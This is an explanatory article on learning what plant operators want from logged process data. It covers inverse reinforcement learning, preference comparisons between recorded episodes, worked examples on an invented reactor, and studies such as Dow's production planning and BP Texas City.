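# Learning What Operators Want from Logged Plant Data Without New Trials

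## What do plant logs record, and what does learning a reward from them mean?

Refineries, chemical works and power stations continuously record how they run. Learning a reward from that record means inferring a formula for what the operators want, one that scores an hour they would call good above an hour they would call bad. Engineers want this formula because software can use it to look for better ways of running the plant, or to check a proposed change, by the operators' own standards. These methods draw on reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program looks for the way of acting that earns the highest total on a given score. Here the score is unknown and has to be inferred from the record. Most tests of the methods come from simulated robots and medicine, and far fewer come from plants.

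### What the control room stores

Most process plants have a central database called a historian. Schmidt, Gärtler and colleagues, in *Workflow mining of operator audit trails*, describe its contents from their work at the equipment maker ABB. It holds signals from sensors and actuators, such as temperatures, flows and valve positions; events, such as alarms; and an audit trail, with an entry each time someone opens a valve, starts a pump or changes a set point (the value an automatic controller tries to hold). These records make up the plant's log. One medium-sized power plant stores 8,000 signals and generates about 80 million events a year.

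Much of a plant log records automatic controllers, and people appear in it mainly when they intervene. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) extracted traces of human actions from the records of a simulated formaldehyde plant, where 92 participants dealt with equipment failures. The traces included how long each person took to switch a valve from automatic to manual, and which alarms they acknowledged or silenced. Real plants store similar data but rarely analyse them, partly because the data are recorded in ways that make analysis hard. Even deciding where one intervention ends and the next begins takes some guesswork. Schmidt and colleagues grouped entries that were close together in time, and were still adjusting how close entries had to be. Anyone who wants to learn from a log must similarly divide years of operation into episodes, which are bounded stretches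 such as one start-up or one hour.

### What never reaches the log

Plant logs mainly lack the operators' reasons. An entry may record that an operator cut the feed at 14:10, but it will not record why, or what else the operator considered and rejected.

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 shows how much plant logs can leave out. It happened while a crew was restarting a tower that splits a hydrocarbon liquid, raffinate, into a light and a heavy part. According to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB)'s *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the night shift's logbook entry read: "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." The day operator took this to mean that only the tower held liquid, but the night shift had also filled the heat exchangers and pipework. Orders about where to send the product then came by phone and radio, and nobody wrote them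 down. The day operator understood that heavy raffinate must not go to storage, so he closed the valve that drains the tower. The colleague who gave the order believed it concerned the light raffinate. A data historian would record only the closed valve from such an exchange. Anyone who read the valve position as a preference would have credited the crew with an aim that came from a misunderstood order.

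The sensor readings can also be wrong. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the level instrument showed 7.9 feet of liquid when the true level was 158 feet. An analyst needs the displayed reading to infer what the operator wanted, but also needs the true level in the tower, which no instrument recorded, to work out what the operator's actions did.

Still, the same computer records showed that across 19 start-ups, operators ran the tower for more than 50 hours with the high-level alarm active and only about five hours with the low-level alarm active. The CSB concluded that they kept the level high on purpose, probably because losing the liquid could wreck the furnace, and interviews with operators supported this. It also concluded that the operators did not know the danger of a high level. So the pattern in the log reflected both a real aim and a gap in knowledge, and the investigators could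 not have separated the two from the level readings alone.

Even a better-run plant probably wouldn't write everything down. *Shift handover*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, recommends that crews hand over face to face, in speech as well as in writing. Some of what operators know is also hard to put into words, and Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025), in *HOFLON*, warn that plants are losing this knowledge as experienced staff retire. Missing information does the most harm when it influenced both the operator's action and the result. Suppose a colleague mentions over the radio that the feed is dirty. The operator lowers the heat, but the dirty feed still spoils the product. In the log, the lower heat appears to be the cause. Statisticians call such an unrecorded influence a hidden confounder.

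### Why not experiment, or write the reward by hand?

Reinforcement learning ordinarily works by trial and error: the program tries actions, observes the results and adjusts. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) warns that such exploration may be dangerous or prohibitively expensive on a running plant. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) calls it infeasible to put partly trained controllers on real production plants. The objection is strongest for start-ups, where a better controller would also be most welcome. Start-ups still depend largely on operators, and a 1996 analysis of 15 years of operations at the oil company Amoco, cited by the CSB, found that incidents were ten times more likely during start-ups than in normal running.

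Plants that do use reinforcement learning avoid the problem. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a conference report sponsored by the project's supplier, Yokogawa, describes a purification tower in Japan where operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. The engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller on it. For six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. It got direct control only after that, and has had it for more than four years.

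A controller still needs a reward to train on, and it is easy to write one that encourages the wrong behaviour. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two examples from the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated control problem. The benchmark's standard reward penalises consumption and fatigue, so a controller can score well by doing almost nothing. A reward that penalises only the squared distance from the set point encourages the controller to swing from one extreme to the other, because it does not penalise control effort.

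Adding the missing terms helps, but someone must then decide how much weight each one gets. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem on a real heating network in a research factory, where operators care about cost, reliable heat, efficiency, wear and emissions. These aims conflict, and several have no market price. The engineers who deployed a controller there used the existing rule-based controller as their reference for the weights, which is defensible but carries over whatever balance that controller struck. Operators often cannot supply the weights on request either. *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (Dixit, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists hidden wear costs, unclear priorities and missing documentation among the reasons. Operators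 can, however, run the plant and say which of two hours went better.

### States, actions and unfamiliar ground

A state is the condition of the plant at one moment, for instance its temperature and concentration. An action is what an operator or controller does then, such as raising the coolant flow. The next state depends on both, with some chance mixed in: in a teaching example from Bloor and colleagues, high coolant flow lowers the temperature nine times in ten and leaves it unchanged otherwise. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A reward is a number for each state and action that expresses how good it is by the operators' standards, and the reward of an episode is the sum over its steps. (Process engineers often write costs and minimise them, which amounts to the same thing with the sign reversed.)

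Offline reinforcement learning looks for a good policy, or way of acting, using only stored data. Durkin and colleagues note that the policy that produced the data, called the logged policy here, can be any combination of manual operation and supervisory control.

The central difficulty is distribution shift, which means that a new policy brings about situations that differ from those in the log. A program picks an action by estimating the total future reward of each candidate and taking the highest. The estimates are about right where the log holds many similar cases. Where it holds none, some estimates are too low and others too high, and the program will tend to pick the ones that are too high. Ordinary reinforcement learning would try the action, see the disappointing result and correct the estimate, but offline learning cannot try the action. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitating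 Reinforcement Learning for Process Control Using Transfer Learning*, call it unrealistic to assume that the log contains everything.

Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, studied a simulated polymer reactor with a log of 100 start-ups under automatic control. The coolant temperature could range from 280 to 400 kelvin, but in the logged runs it stayed between 340.1 and 344.4. A controller that chose the action with the highest predicted return failed in 13 of 15 runs. When the researchers subtracted three times the estimated uncertainty from each prediction, a form of caution known as pessimism, none of 15 runs failed.

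The researchers in that experiment wrote the reward themselves, so the reward was correct and the controller failed only because its predictions were wrong. A learned reward is also an estimate, and it can be wrong for the same states, those missing from the data.

### An invented reactor

A small example makes the problem concrete. It is invented, and so are all its numbers. A reactor yields more when operators run it hotter. For a one-hour episode, the true reward is

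R = P − 0.2M − 0.1V,

where P is tonnes of product, M is minutes of off-specification product and V is the number of valve moves. Five off-specification minutes cancel one tonne, and so do ten valve moves. In the log, 98% of hours lie between 170 and 180 °C and 2% between 180 and 185 °C. No hour lies above 185 °C.

Suppose a rival reward, R′, equals R minus 1 for each degree above 185 °C. Someone might propose it because extreme heat fouls the vessel, leaving deposits that a later shift must clean out. R and R′ give the same score for every hour in the log, but at 190 °C they differ by 5, which is worth five tonnes of product. R is correct in this example, but an engineer who has only the log cannot know that. If the engineer chooses R′, the plant loses the extra yield, whereas choosing R in a plant where R′ is correct would foul the vessel.

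### From answers to numbers

People's answers are not perfectly consistent, so a method that learns from them needs some account of how answers relate to rewards. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. The probability that an operator prefers episode A to episode B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

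The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The outcome is therefore nearly random when the rewards are close, and rarely favors the lower reward when they are far apart.

Suppose the plant made 12 tonnes in hour A, with ten off-specification minutes, and 11 tonnes in hour B, with none. Operators made four valve moves in each hour. Then R(A) = 12 − 2 − 0.4 = 9.6 and R(B) = 11 − 0.4 = 10.6, so operators should prefer B about 73% of the time.

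Learning a reward reverses this calculation. If the unknown weight on off-specification minutes is w, the lead of B over A is 10w − 1. If 73 answers in 100 favour B, the lead must be about 1, and w about 0.2. With many different pairs and several unknown weights, a computer searches for the reward that makes the given answers most probable. Disagreements among the answers help to estimate w, because if all 100 favoured B, the data would show only that w is large. The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding the same constant to the reward of every episode does not change the probabilities.

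### Four kinds of evidence

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the operators' logged choices make sense. Lin and colleagues compare this to understanding the intention behind experts' behaviour rather than copying it. On the invented reactor, operators who were maximising R and knew that heat raises yield would have gone above 185 °C. They did not, which seems to support R′, but a standing instruction or an unquestioned habit would have produced the same log.

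Alternatively, one can show operators pairs of recorded episodes and ask which is better. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) developed this approach on simulated robots. It requires no new actions on the plant, and the recorded episodes don't have to show good operation. However, no number of these comparisons can help choose between R and R′, because the two agree on every recorded hour and so assign the same probability to every possible answer.

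A "what if" question is about an action that nobody took at a recorded moment. For example, if the log shows the reactor at 184 °C, the question might be what would have happened if the operator had raised it to 190 °C. An operator who worries about fouling can mention it in the answer. The log does not record what would have followed the other action (the counterfactual outcome), so the operator's experience or a model has to supply it.

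Finally, operators can judge simulated runs. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, fit a model of the system to stored data, use it to simulate new episodes, and ask for preferences between them. Suppose a plant model predicts that an hour at 190 °C would make 14 tonnes, with no off-specification minutes and four valve moves. That hour scores 13.6 under R, so operators should prefer it to hour B 95% of the time. Under R′ it scores 8.6, so they should prefer it only 12% of the time. A handful of answers would separate the two rewards if the 14-tonne prediction is right, but this log has no hour above 185 °C to check it against.

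## Can operators' aims be inferred from what they did?

Operators' aims can be inferred from their actions to some extent. Researchers have inferred planners' aims from real production plans at a chemical company, and an expert there agreed with most of the results. But several reward functions can usually explain the same choices, and the methods give wrong results when people were following a rule or a habit.

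### How the search works

Inverse reinforcement learning, the search for a reward behind recorded choices, goes back to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give software a reward to train on. Economists were already working on a similar problem. John Rust, for instance, had studied what the timing of a bus company's engine replacements implied about its costs. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the economists' standard model and a common one in machine learning are mathematically the same.

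Usually, an engineer lists the quantities that might matter to the operators, and the software gives each a trial weight. The software then computes how someone would run the plant to maximise the weighted total, compares this behaviour with the log, and adjusts the weights. It repeats these steps until the computed behaviour matches the log.

In the invented reactor, the trial reward initially has no penalty for valve moves. The best policy under that reward makes 12 moves an hour, but operators in the log make four. They seem to avoid moving valves, so the software adds a penalty. At 0.3 per move, the computed policy makes only two moves an hour. At 0.1 it makes four, matching the log, and the search stops.

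People do not always take the best action, so the software assumes only that they take better actions more often. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward that an operator can expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. The probability of choosing a is

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. With two actions, this is the same logistic formula as in the Bradley-Terry model. If operators in one state lower the heat 73 times in 100 and otherwise leave it alone, lowering the heat has a lead of about 1 in Q.

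However, Q includes everything that happens later as well as the reward. To separate the two, the software has to predict where each action leads. The log shows how often operators chose each action, but the rest of the calculation depends on a plant model.

Inverse optimization is a close relative that suits decisions people make all at once, such as a production plan. The analyst writes down the constraints, such as tank sizes, and looks for cost weights that make the recorded plans look nearly optimal. For each recorded plan, the shortfall is

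ε = cost of the recorded plan − cost of the cheapest feasible plan,

with both costs computed under the trial weights. The software looks for weights that make the total shortfall small. It must rule out setting every weight to zero, because then all plans would cost nothing and every plan would look perfect.

### What Dow's planners wanted

Dixit and colleagues applied inverse optimization to a plant owned by the Dow Chemical Company. To their knowledge, theirs was the first published study to do this with real production planning data. The plant makes eight products on one production unit, always in the same order. Planners mainly decide how long to make each product before switching to the next. Each product's run is called a campaign, and one pass through all eight products is called a cycle.

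The researchers had 70 past plans, each covering 200 time periods. They fitted the weights to 50 plans, tested them on the other 20, and repeated this with five random splits. The plans came from several planners, but the researchers treated these planners as one person with one set of aims.

The researchers drew the candidate aims from an interview with a planner and turned them into seven cost terms. One was the cost of holding inventory. Four penalised stock above or below its desired range at the start or end of a campaign. The last two penalised irregular cycle lengths and gaps in production.

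No computer could compare each recorded plan with every feasible alternative, so the software alternated between two steps for at most 20 rounds. It first found weights under which the recorded plans scored well against a short list of alternatives. It then searched for new alternatives that scored better under those weights and added them to the list.

A model with holding costs alone, an engineer's usual starting point, predicted much lower stock than the planners kept. Predictions improved with five cost terms and again with all seven. In the full model, the weight on holding costs was zero. An expert planner explained that planners never calculate these costs and instead keep stock within the desired ranges. Planners dealt with inventory costs through those ranges, which were already among the model's terms, so the zero weight did not mean that the costs were unimportant to Dow. A fitted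 weight depends on which other terms the analyst includes.

The researchers drew eleven hypotheses from the weights and put them to the expert, who confirmed nine.

| Hypothesis drawn from the weights | Expert's answer |
|---|---|
| Planners do not consider holding costs directly | True |
| Too little stock is worse than too much | True: planners do not want to miss sales |
| Stock at the end of a campaign matters more than at the start | False |
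| Consistent cycle lengths are important | True |
| Planners strongly want to avoid downtime | True |
| Planners balance avoiding gaps against keeping stock in range | False |
| Planners care less about the later part of a plan | True: they will revise it anyway |
| Avoiding low stock matters more in the early part | True: that is when real orders arrive |
| Consistent cycle lengths matter more in the later part | True |
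| Stock at the start of a campaign matters more than at the end | True |
| Some products matter more than others | True |

The mistake about the end of a campaign came from an overly simple reward, which gave each aim a single weight across all 200 periods. The expert said planners look at both the start and the end, but that the start matters more if anything, because they can still change the plan before the campaign finishes. When the researchers fitted separate weights to four blocks of 50 periods, low stock at the start of a campaign got more weight than low stock at the end, especially in the early blocks.

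The mistake about production gaps came from the data. The fitted penalty on gaps was smaller than the penalties on low stock, which suggested that planners weighed gaps against low stock. The expert said planners do not normally consider idling the plant because it almost never brings a significant benefit. But the plans contained a few short gaps that the researchers could not explain. A very heavy penalty could not have reproduced those gaps, so the fitted penalty was lighter. The gaps probably had a cause outside the data, but the software fitted them as a preference of the planners.

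Nine out of eleven is encouraging, but the test was weaker than that figure suggests. Almost any planner would agree that downtime is bad. The hypothesis that the start of a campaign matters more repeated what the expert had said when rejecting the opposite hypothesis. The expert also agreed that some products matter more than others, but the researchers never learned whether their weights identified the right ones. They point out that a large penalty on low stock of one product could also mean its demand forecasts were regularly too low.

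The data also consisted of planners' decisions rather than operators' actions in a control room. The plant carried out only the first few periods of each plan before someone revised it. The researchers knew the planning constraints exactly, and they credit this for the reasonable predictions they got from only 50 plans. Anyone working from a control-room log has to estimate both how the plant responds and what the operators want.

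### Tests on simulated reactors

The work on process control uses simulated plants, and the "experts" in it are automatic controllers.

Mowbray, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Using process data to generate an optimal control policy*, simulated a heated tank reactor whose controller had to bring temperature and concentration to new set points. They recorded 500 runs under a well-tuned controller. For each variable, the candidate reward had terms for the distance from the set point, the accumulated error, and how fast the error was changing. After four rounds of adjusting the weights on these terms, the computed policy behaved much like the original controller. Its total score for keeping the concentration close to the set point was 21.4, against the controller's 21.6.

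Mowbray and colleagues then repeated the exercise with a sluggish controller that often failed to reach the set point. This time the fitted weights on closeness were negative, at −0.26 for concentration and −0.18 for temperature, so the learned reward penalised reaching the set point. The controller was meant to reach it but was badly tuned. They could see the mistake because they had set up the controller themselves. An engineer with a log of poor operation might not notice it.

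To fix this, the researchers added a second step that let the policy keep learning by trial and error on the simulated process. Two rounds, taking 24 minutes, produced a controller that was faster than the sluggish one and did not overshoot. But this step is not offline learning, because on a real plant it would mean trying new actions. It also used a reward that the researchers wrote by hand, so the improvement is evidence that the copied policy was a useful starting point, but not evidence for the learned reward.

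A further complication is that real plants run in different modes, with different feeds or set points, and the log mixes them together. In *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) added a neural network that infers the mode from a stretch of data, so that the reward and the policy can differ between modes. A second network learns to distinguish recorded behaviour from the policy's, and its output supplies the reward. The policy trains on that reward until its behaviour is hard to distinguish from the record.

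They tested this on two simulated systems. One was a bioreactor whose two modes differed in one process constant. The other was a stirred-tank reactor whose temperature set point either rose from 88 to 90 °C or fell to 86 °C. Each experiment used 2,112 recorded runs. In two of the three experiments, the expert was another reinforcement-learning program. In the third, it was a conventional controller that responds to current and accumulated error, and each run lasted 50 simulated minutes.

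The learned policies handled both modes, although one left a small steady error in the tank's temperature. Lin and colleagues present the results as plots without error figures, so it is hard to say how good the match was. The training repeatedly runs the current policy to produce new examples, which a plant could do only with a simulator, although they describe it as purely offline.

Mowbray and colleagues hope that their method can also capture what human operators know, but neither group used data from human operators. *Imitation Learning from Operator Experiences for a Real time CNC Machine Controller* (2023) used a month of such data from a computer-controlled cutting machine that was making the same part repeatedly. The researchers used behavioural cloning, which copies actions without using a reward, to train models to predict the operators' feed rates from sensor readings. The best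 models clearly beat a baseline. This suggests that operators' actions follow patterns a program can learn, but it does not show what the operators were trying to achieve.

### Working from the log alone

The loop has to compute how someone would act under each trial reward, which it cannot do without a simulator. One solution is to fit a plant model to the log first. In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) fitted several models that predict the next state and used them to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. They then ran the loop inside the fitted model and subtracted a penalty from the reward wherever the uncertainty was high, which is a form of pessimism.

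They also proved that the model needs to be accurate only for the states and actions that the expert visits. This helps with plant data, because the logs cover little else. But the guarantee concerns only how well the learned reward reproduces the expert's behaviour, so the reward could still be wrong for states that the expert never visited.

The tests used simulated robots and 5,000 expert demonstrations. On a two-legged runner, the expert scored 12,175 and direct copying scored 4,472. The new method scored 11,231 when the data for fitting the model included expert runs, and 7,641 when the data came only from a mediocre policy. On a one-legged hopper with mediocre data, it scored 2,453, below copying's 2,801. The quality of the fitted model matters, and its errors can distort the policy as well as the reward.

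Later methods try to avoid simulated runs. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) estimates the value of actions directly from the stored data, keeps those estimates low for unfamiliar actions, and updates the reward to match. Kang describes another 2025 method that corrects for having only one logged outcome for each action at each moment, which causes ordinary fitting to confuse random variation in the plant with errors in the estimate. These methods help extract more information from a log, but they cannot supply data on actions that nobody took.

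### Different rewards, same log

On the invented reactor, R and R′ differ only above 185 °C, where the log has no data. Suppose an engineer runs the loop on this log anyway, with a plant model that predicts 14 tonnes an hour at 190 °C. As before, an hour at 190 °C would score 13.6 under R and 8.6 under R′, while an ordinary good hour scores 10.6 under both.

If we treat each hour as a free choice between running normally and running at 190 °C, operators who wanted R would choose 190 °C about 95% of the time. The chance that they would stay below 185 °C for ten hours in a row is less than one in ten trillion, compared with about 28% for operators who wanted R′. The software will therefore infer R′, and every extra month of logs will make that answer look more certain.

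But R is correct in this example. The operators may have stayed below 185 °C because a standing instruction required it. If the engineer knows this and removes the actions that lead above 185 °C from the calculation, the two rewards predict exactly the same behaviour, so no quantity of such logs can distinguish them. Choosing between them requires an assumption about why nobody went above 185 °C. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves more generally that changing the reward where the observed policy never goes does not change the optimal behaviour.

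There is also an ambiguity inside the range that the log covers. Attach any number Φ(s) to each state, and define a new reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)],

where s′ is the next state, E is the average over where the action might lead, and β is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Kang proves that r and r̃ lead to exactly the same behaviour. The reverse also holds in this model. If two rewards lead to the same behaviour on the same plant, they differ by a term of this form. The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar established this in 2002, and it remains true however much data there is.

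For example, let Φ be 3 at 180 °C and 0 at 170 °C, and ignore β. The new reward is 3 points lower than the old one whenever operators heat the reactor from 170 to 180 °C, and 3 points higher when they cool it again. These adjustments cancel, so operators would run the reactor just as they did before. But anyone who read the new reward as a description of the operators would think that they disliked heating and enjoyed cooling.

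This does no harm while the plant stays the same. But the adjustment includes a prediction of the next state, so it depends on how the plant responds. After a change of catalyst, for example, the terms may no longer cancel, and the two rewards can lead to different actions. This is a serious limitation because a reward is most useful when conditions change and the old actions no longer fit.

Lin and colleagues cite a result that their type of training can recover the true reward, up to a constant, if that reward depends only on the state. Kang shows that the plant must also have no random variation, the log must cover suitably connected states, and the training must reach an exact solution. Few plants would meet all of these conditions. The bioreactor test did not, because its true reward penalised large changes in the controls and so depended on actions as well as states.

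Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming that the reward of one action is known in every state. In the bus study, that action was replacing the engine. On a plant, the obvious choice is to give "do nothing" a reward of zero, but this scores doing nothing the same whether the reactor is making good product or waste. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that a rule like this picks one representative from a family of equivalent rewards. That representative is the operators' actual reward only if the assumed value is right.

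One could instead keep every reward that fits the log. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) study this set, which contains every reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. They prove that no method can learn the set from a log that leaves some actions untried, even with unlimited data, because the set depends on what those actions would have done. On the reactor, R fits if running at 190 °C would spoil the product, but not if it would yield 14 tonnes.

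They therefore compute two other sets. The smaller one holds the rewards that fit no matter what the untried actions would do, and the larger one holds those that fit in at least one possible case. R and R′ both belong to the larger set but not the smaller one, since a high enough yield at 190 °C would justify going there even under R′. A reward of 0 for whatever the operators did and −1 for anything else does belong to the smaller set, but maximizing it only means copying the operators. The larger set is probably more useful in practice, because an engineer can use it to rule out any proposed reward under which the operators' actions could not have been optimal, whatever the untried actions would do.

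### When operators are not optimising

All of these methods assume that people act, at least roughly, to get the highest reward. That is often untrue of a plant log.

Where an automatic controller acted, a fitted reward can reflect poor tuning instead of anyone's aims, as it did with the sluggish reactor controller. An analyst would probably learn more from the choices people made themselves, such as changing a set point or switching a valve to manual. But these choices are far less common, and many happen during upsets.

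Procedures also make operators' aims harder to infer. If the start-up procedure calls for a 30-minute hold, the log will show the hold whatever the operators think of it. The fitted reward may then reflect the aims of whoever wrote the procedure, perhaps years ago and for a different feed. Dixit and colleagues avoided much of this by putting Dow's established business rules into the constraints, so that the weights had to account only for the choices left to the planners. The same approach should work for written procedures in a control room, but it is much harder to apply to unwritten habits.

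Operators can also be wrong about the plant. Zeng and colleagues note that the preferences implied by someone's actions depend on how that person expects the world to respond. During start-ups at Texas City, crews kept the tower level high without knowing the danger. An analyst who used an accurate model of the tower to fit a reward to those start-ups might conclude that the crews did not mind the risk of an explosion.

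The formula for choice probabilities allows for some inconsistency. Kang points out that this can mean either that people act somewhat randomly or that they have private reasons at each moment that the log does not show. Both readings produce identical data, so we cannot tell from a log which is right. But the second requires the private reasons to be independent from one moment to the next. A dirty feed that lasts a whole shift would violate that requirement by influencing hundreds of actions in the same direction, and the software could easily treat that influence as a preference.

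*Reward Compatibility* (2025) allows for worse performance explicitly. It considers experts whose total falls short of the best possible by an amount within a known range, and the set of rewards consistent with that. On a plant, somebody would have to supply the range. A wide enough range would readmit the correct reward for the sluggish controller, but also many wrong ones. In the Dow study, exposing the two wrong readings took a conversation with a planner.

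## What can operators teach by comparing recorded episodes?

Operators can teach software how they weigh one aim against another by saying which of two recorded episodes went better. In some simulated tests, 10 to 15 well-chosen comparisons were enough to train a policy almost as good as one trained on the true reward. But operators can judge only what the log contains. The evidence also comes from simulated robots, mazes, video games and a set of masses on springs, not from plants.

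### What one answer changes

The invented reactor's log has two new episodes. In episode A, the reactor made 10 tonnes of product, with 5 off-specification minutes and 5 valve moves. In episode B, operators pushed it harder and got 12 tonnes, with 20 off-specification minutes and 10 valve moves. Under the true reward, A scores 10 − 1 − 0.5 = 8.5 and B scores 12 − 4 − 1 = 7.0. A's score is 1.5 higher, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that an operator will prefer A with probability 0.82.

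An engineer who does not know the weights might consider two candidates. The strict weighting, which is the true one, subtracts 0.2 for each off-specification minute, while the lenient weighting subtracts 0.05. Both subtract 0.1 for each valve move. Under the lenient weighting, A scores 9.25 and B scores 10.0, so an operator would prefer A with probability 0.32.

Suppose the engineer starts out thinking the two weightings equally plausible, and an operator then prefers A. The strict weighting gave that answer a probability of 0.82 and the lenient one gave it 0.32, so the plausibility of the strict weighting rises from 50% to

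0.82 / (0.82 + 0.32) = 72%.

If a second operator independently prefers A, it rises to 87%. Had the first operator preferred B, it would have fallen to 21%.

*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes how, if operators never made mistakes, each answer would rule out every weighting that predicts the opposite. With the weight on valve moves fixed at 0.1, a preference for A would rule out any penalty below 0.1 per off-specification minute. Operators do make mistakes, so it is safer to treat a contradicted weighting as less plausible than to discard it after one answer.

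### Choosing the next question

A year of operation contains 8,760 one-hour episodes, which can be paired in about 38 million ways. No operator will compare more than a tiny fraction of these pairs, so the software has to choose which ones to show.

*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021) proposed a way to learn what people want by having them compare episodes drawn only from stored data. Most earlier methods showed people new runs, which required operating or simulating the system. Shin and colleagues extended the method in 2023 under the name Offline Preference-based Reward Learning.

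The software cuts the log into short segments and shows an operator a few random pairs to compare. It then fits seven neural networks to the answers, each estimating the reward. Because the networks start from different random settings, their predictions tend to be similar where the answers leave little doubt and to differ elsewhere. The software finds the pair on which the predictions differ most, shows it to the operator, refits the networks and repeats. After the last comparison, it scores every recorded step with the learned reward and trains a policy on the scored log by offline reinforcement learning.

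The simplest measure of disagreement counts votes. If a fraction p of the networks predict that the operator will prefer the first episode, the pair scores

p(1 − p).

With seven networks, a unanimous vote scores 0, a six-to-one vote scores 0.12, and a four-to-three vote scores 0.24.

Information gain also takes account of how confident each network is. It uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an answer is, which runs from 0 bits for a certain answer to 1 bit for a coin toss:

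information gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions.

For episodes A and B, the strict and lenient weightings predict 0.82 and 0.32, which average 0.57. The entropy of that average is 0.99 bits. The separate predictions have entropies of 0.69 and 0.91 bits, which average 0.80. The gain is therefore 0.19 bits, about a fifth of the 1 bit needed to settle which weighting is right.

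Now suppose the two episodes were nearly identical. Both weightings would predict about 0.5, so the operator's answer would be as unpredictable as a coin toss. But both terms in the formula would be about 1 bit, so the gain would be about zero, because the answer would not favour either weighting.

Vote counting can miss how strongly the networks disagree. Two networks that predict 51% and 49% split their votes as evenly as two that predict 95% and 5%, but the information gain is close to zero for the first pair and 0.71 bits for the second.

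### A circuit that no segment contained

A test by Shin and colleagues shows that comparisons can teach more than copying the log would. The log recorded a simulated robot, little more than a moving point, travelling between random places on a five-by-three grid. No recorded segment contained a complete counter-clockwise circuit. One of the researchers compared pairs of segments, preferring those that fitted such a circuit. The reward learned from these comparisons was highest for combinations of position and velocity that fitted the circuit, and a policy trained on it circled the grid indefinitely.

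This worked because the reward scores individual states, so offline learning could join pieces of different runs. After 25 chosen questions, the same approach taught a policy to reach a goal in a maze while going around an area its supervisor wanted it to avoid. In another test, the log held 1,000 runs of random pushes on a cart with a hinged pole. The pole was balanced and in view for an average of 23 of 200 steps in the log, and for 111 under the learned policy.

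On a plant, a policy might similarly combine one crew's smooth warm-up with another crew's careful introduction of feed, but the second piece has to be able to start from the state in which the first one ends. Position and velocity described the robot in the grid test completely, whereas plant sensors rarely describe a plant so well. If the second crew had a cleaner heat exchanger, for example, the two pieces might not fit together even though their recorded readings match.

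### Do chosen questions beat random ones?

Shin and colleagues compared five ways of choosing questions. The table gives results for five simulated tasks that they chose because a constant reward gave poor results on them. A program answered the questions using the true reward. A score of 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward, and 0 matches one that acts at random. The dropout methods get varied predictions from a single network by switching off random parts of it.

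| Task | Random questions | Seven networks, disagreement | Seven networks, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| Two-legged runner | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

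Choosing questions rather than asking them at random often helped, but no single rule was reliably best. Disagreement among seven networks came first on three of the five tasks. It did not beat random questions on merging traffic, according to Shin and colleagues' figures, although they conclude that it did on all five tasks. The ranking also depended on the algorithm that trained the policy. With a different algorithm, disagreement among seven networks scored 54.8 on the small maze, against 87.0 for random questions and 102.3 for dropout disagreement. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

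Six volunteers also gave 100 answers each about the medium maze. The networks took too long to refit between questions, so the volunteers judged random pairs and the software picked 15 of their answers afterwards. Policies trained on answers picked by disagreement had an average raw score of 117, compared with 120 for answers picked at random and 135 for policies trained on the true reward. When the researchers pooled all 600 answers, the two methods performed equally well. They suspect that choosing matters more when there are more pairs to choose from. A plant log would supply many pairs.

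Control engineers have tried learning from comparisons in model predictive control, where a controller repeatedly uses a model to plan ahead, picks the plan that scores best on an objective function, and carries out the plan's first step. In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) learned that function by comparing simulated runs of three masses joined by springs. A scripted rule answered the comparisons in place of an expert operator. After 20 random comparisons, the learned function correctly predicted 92% of the answers for unseen pairs, and after 400 it predicted 99.4%.

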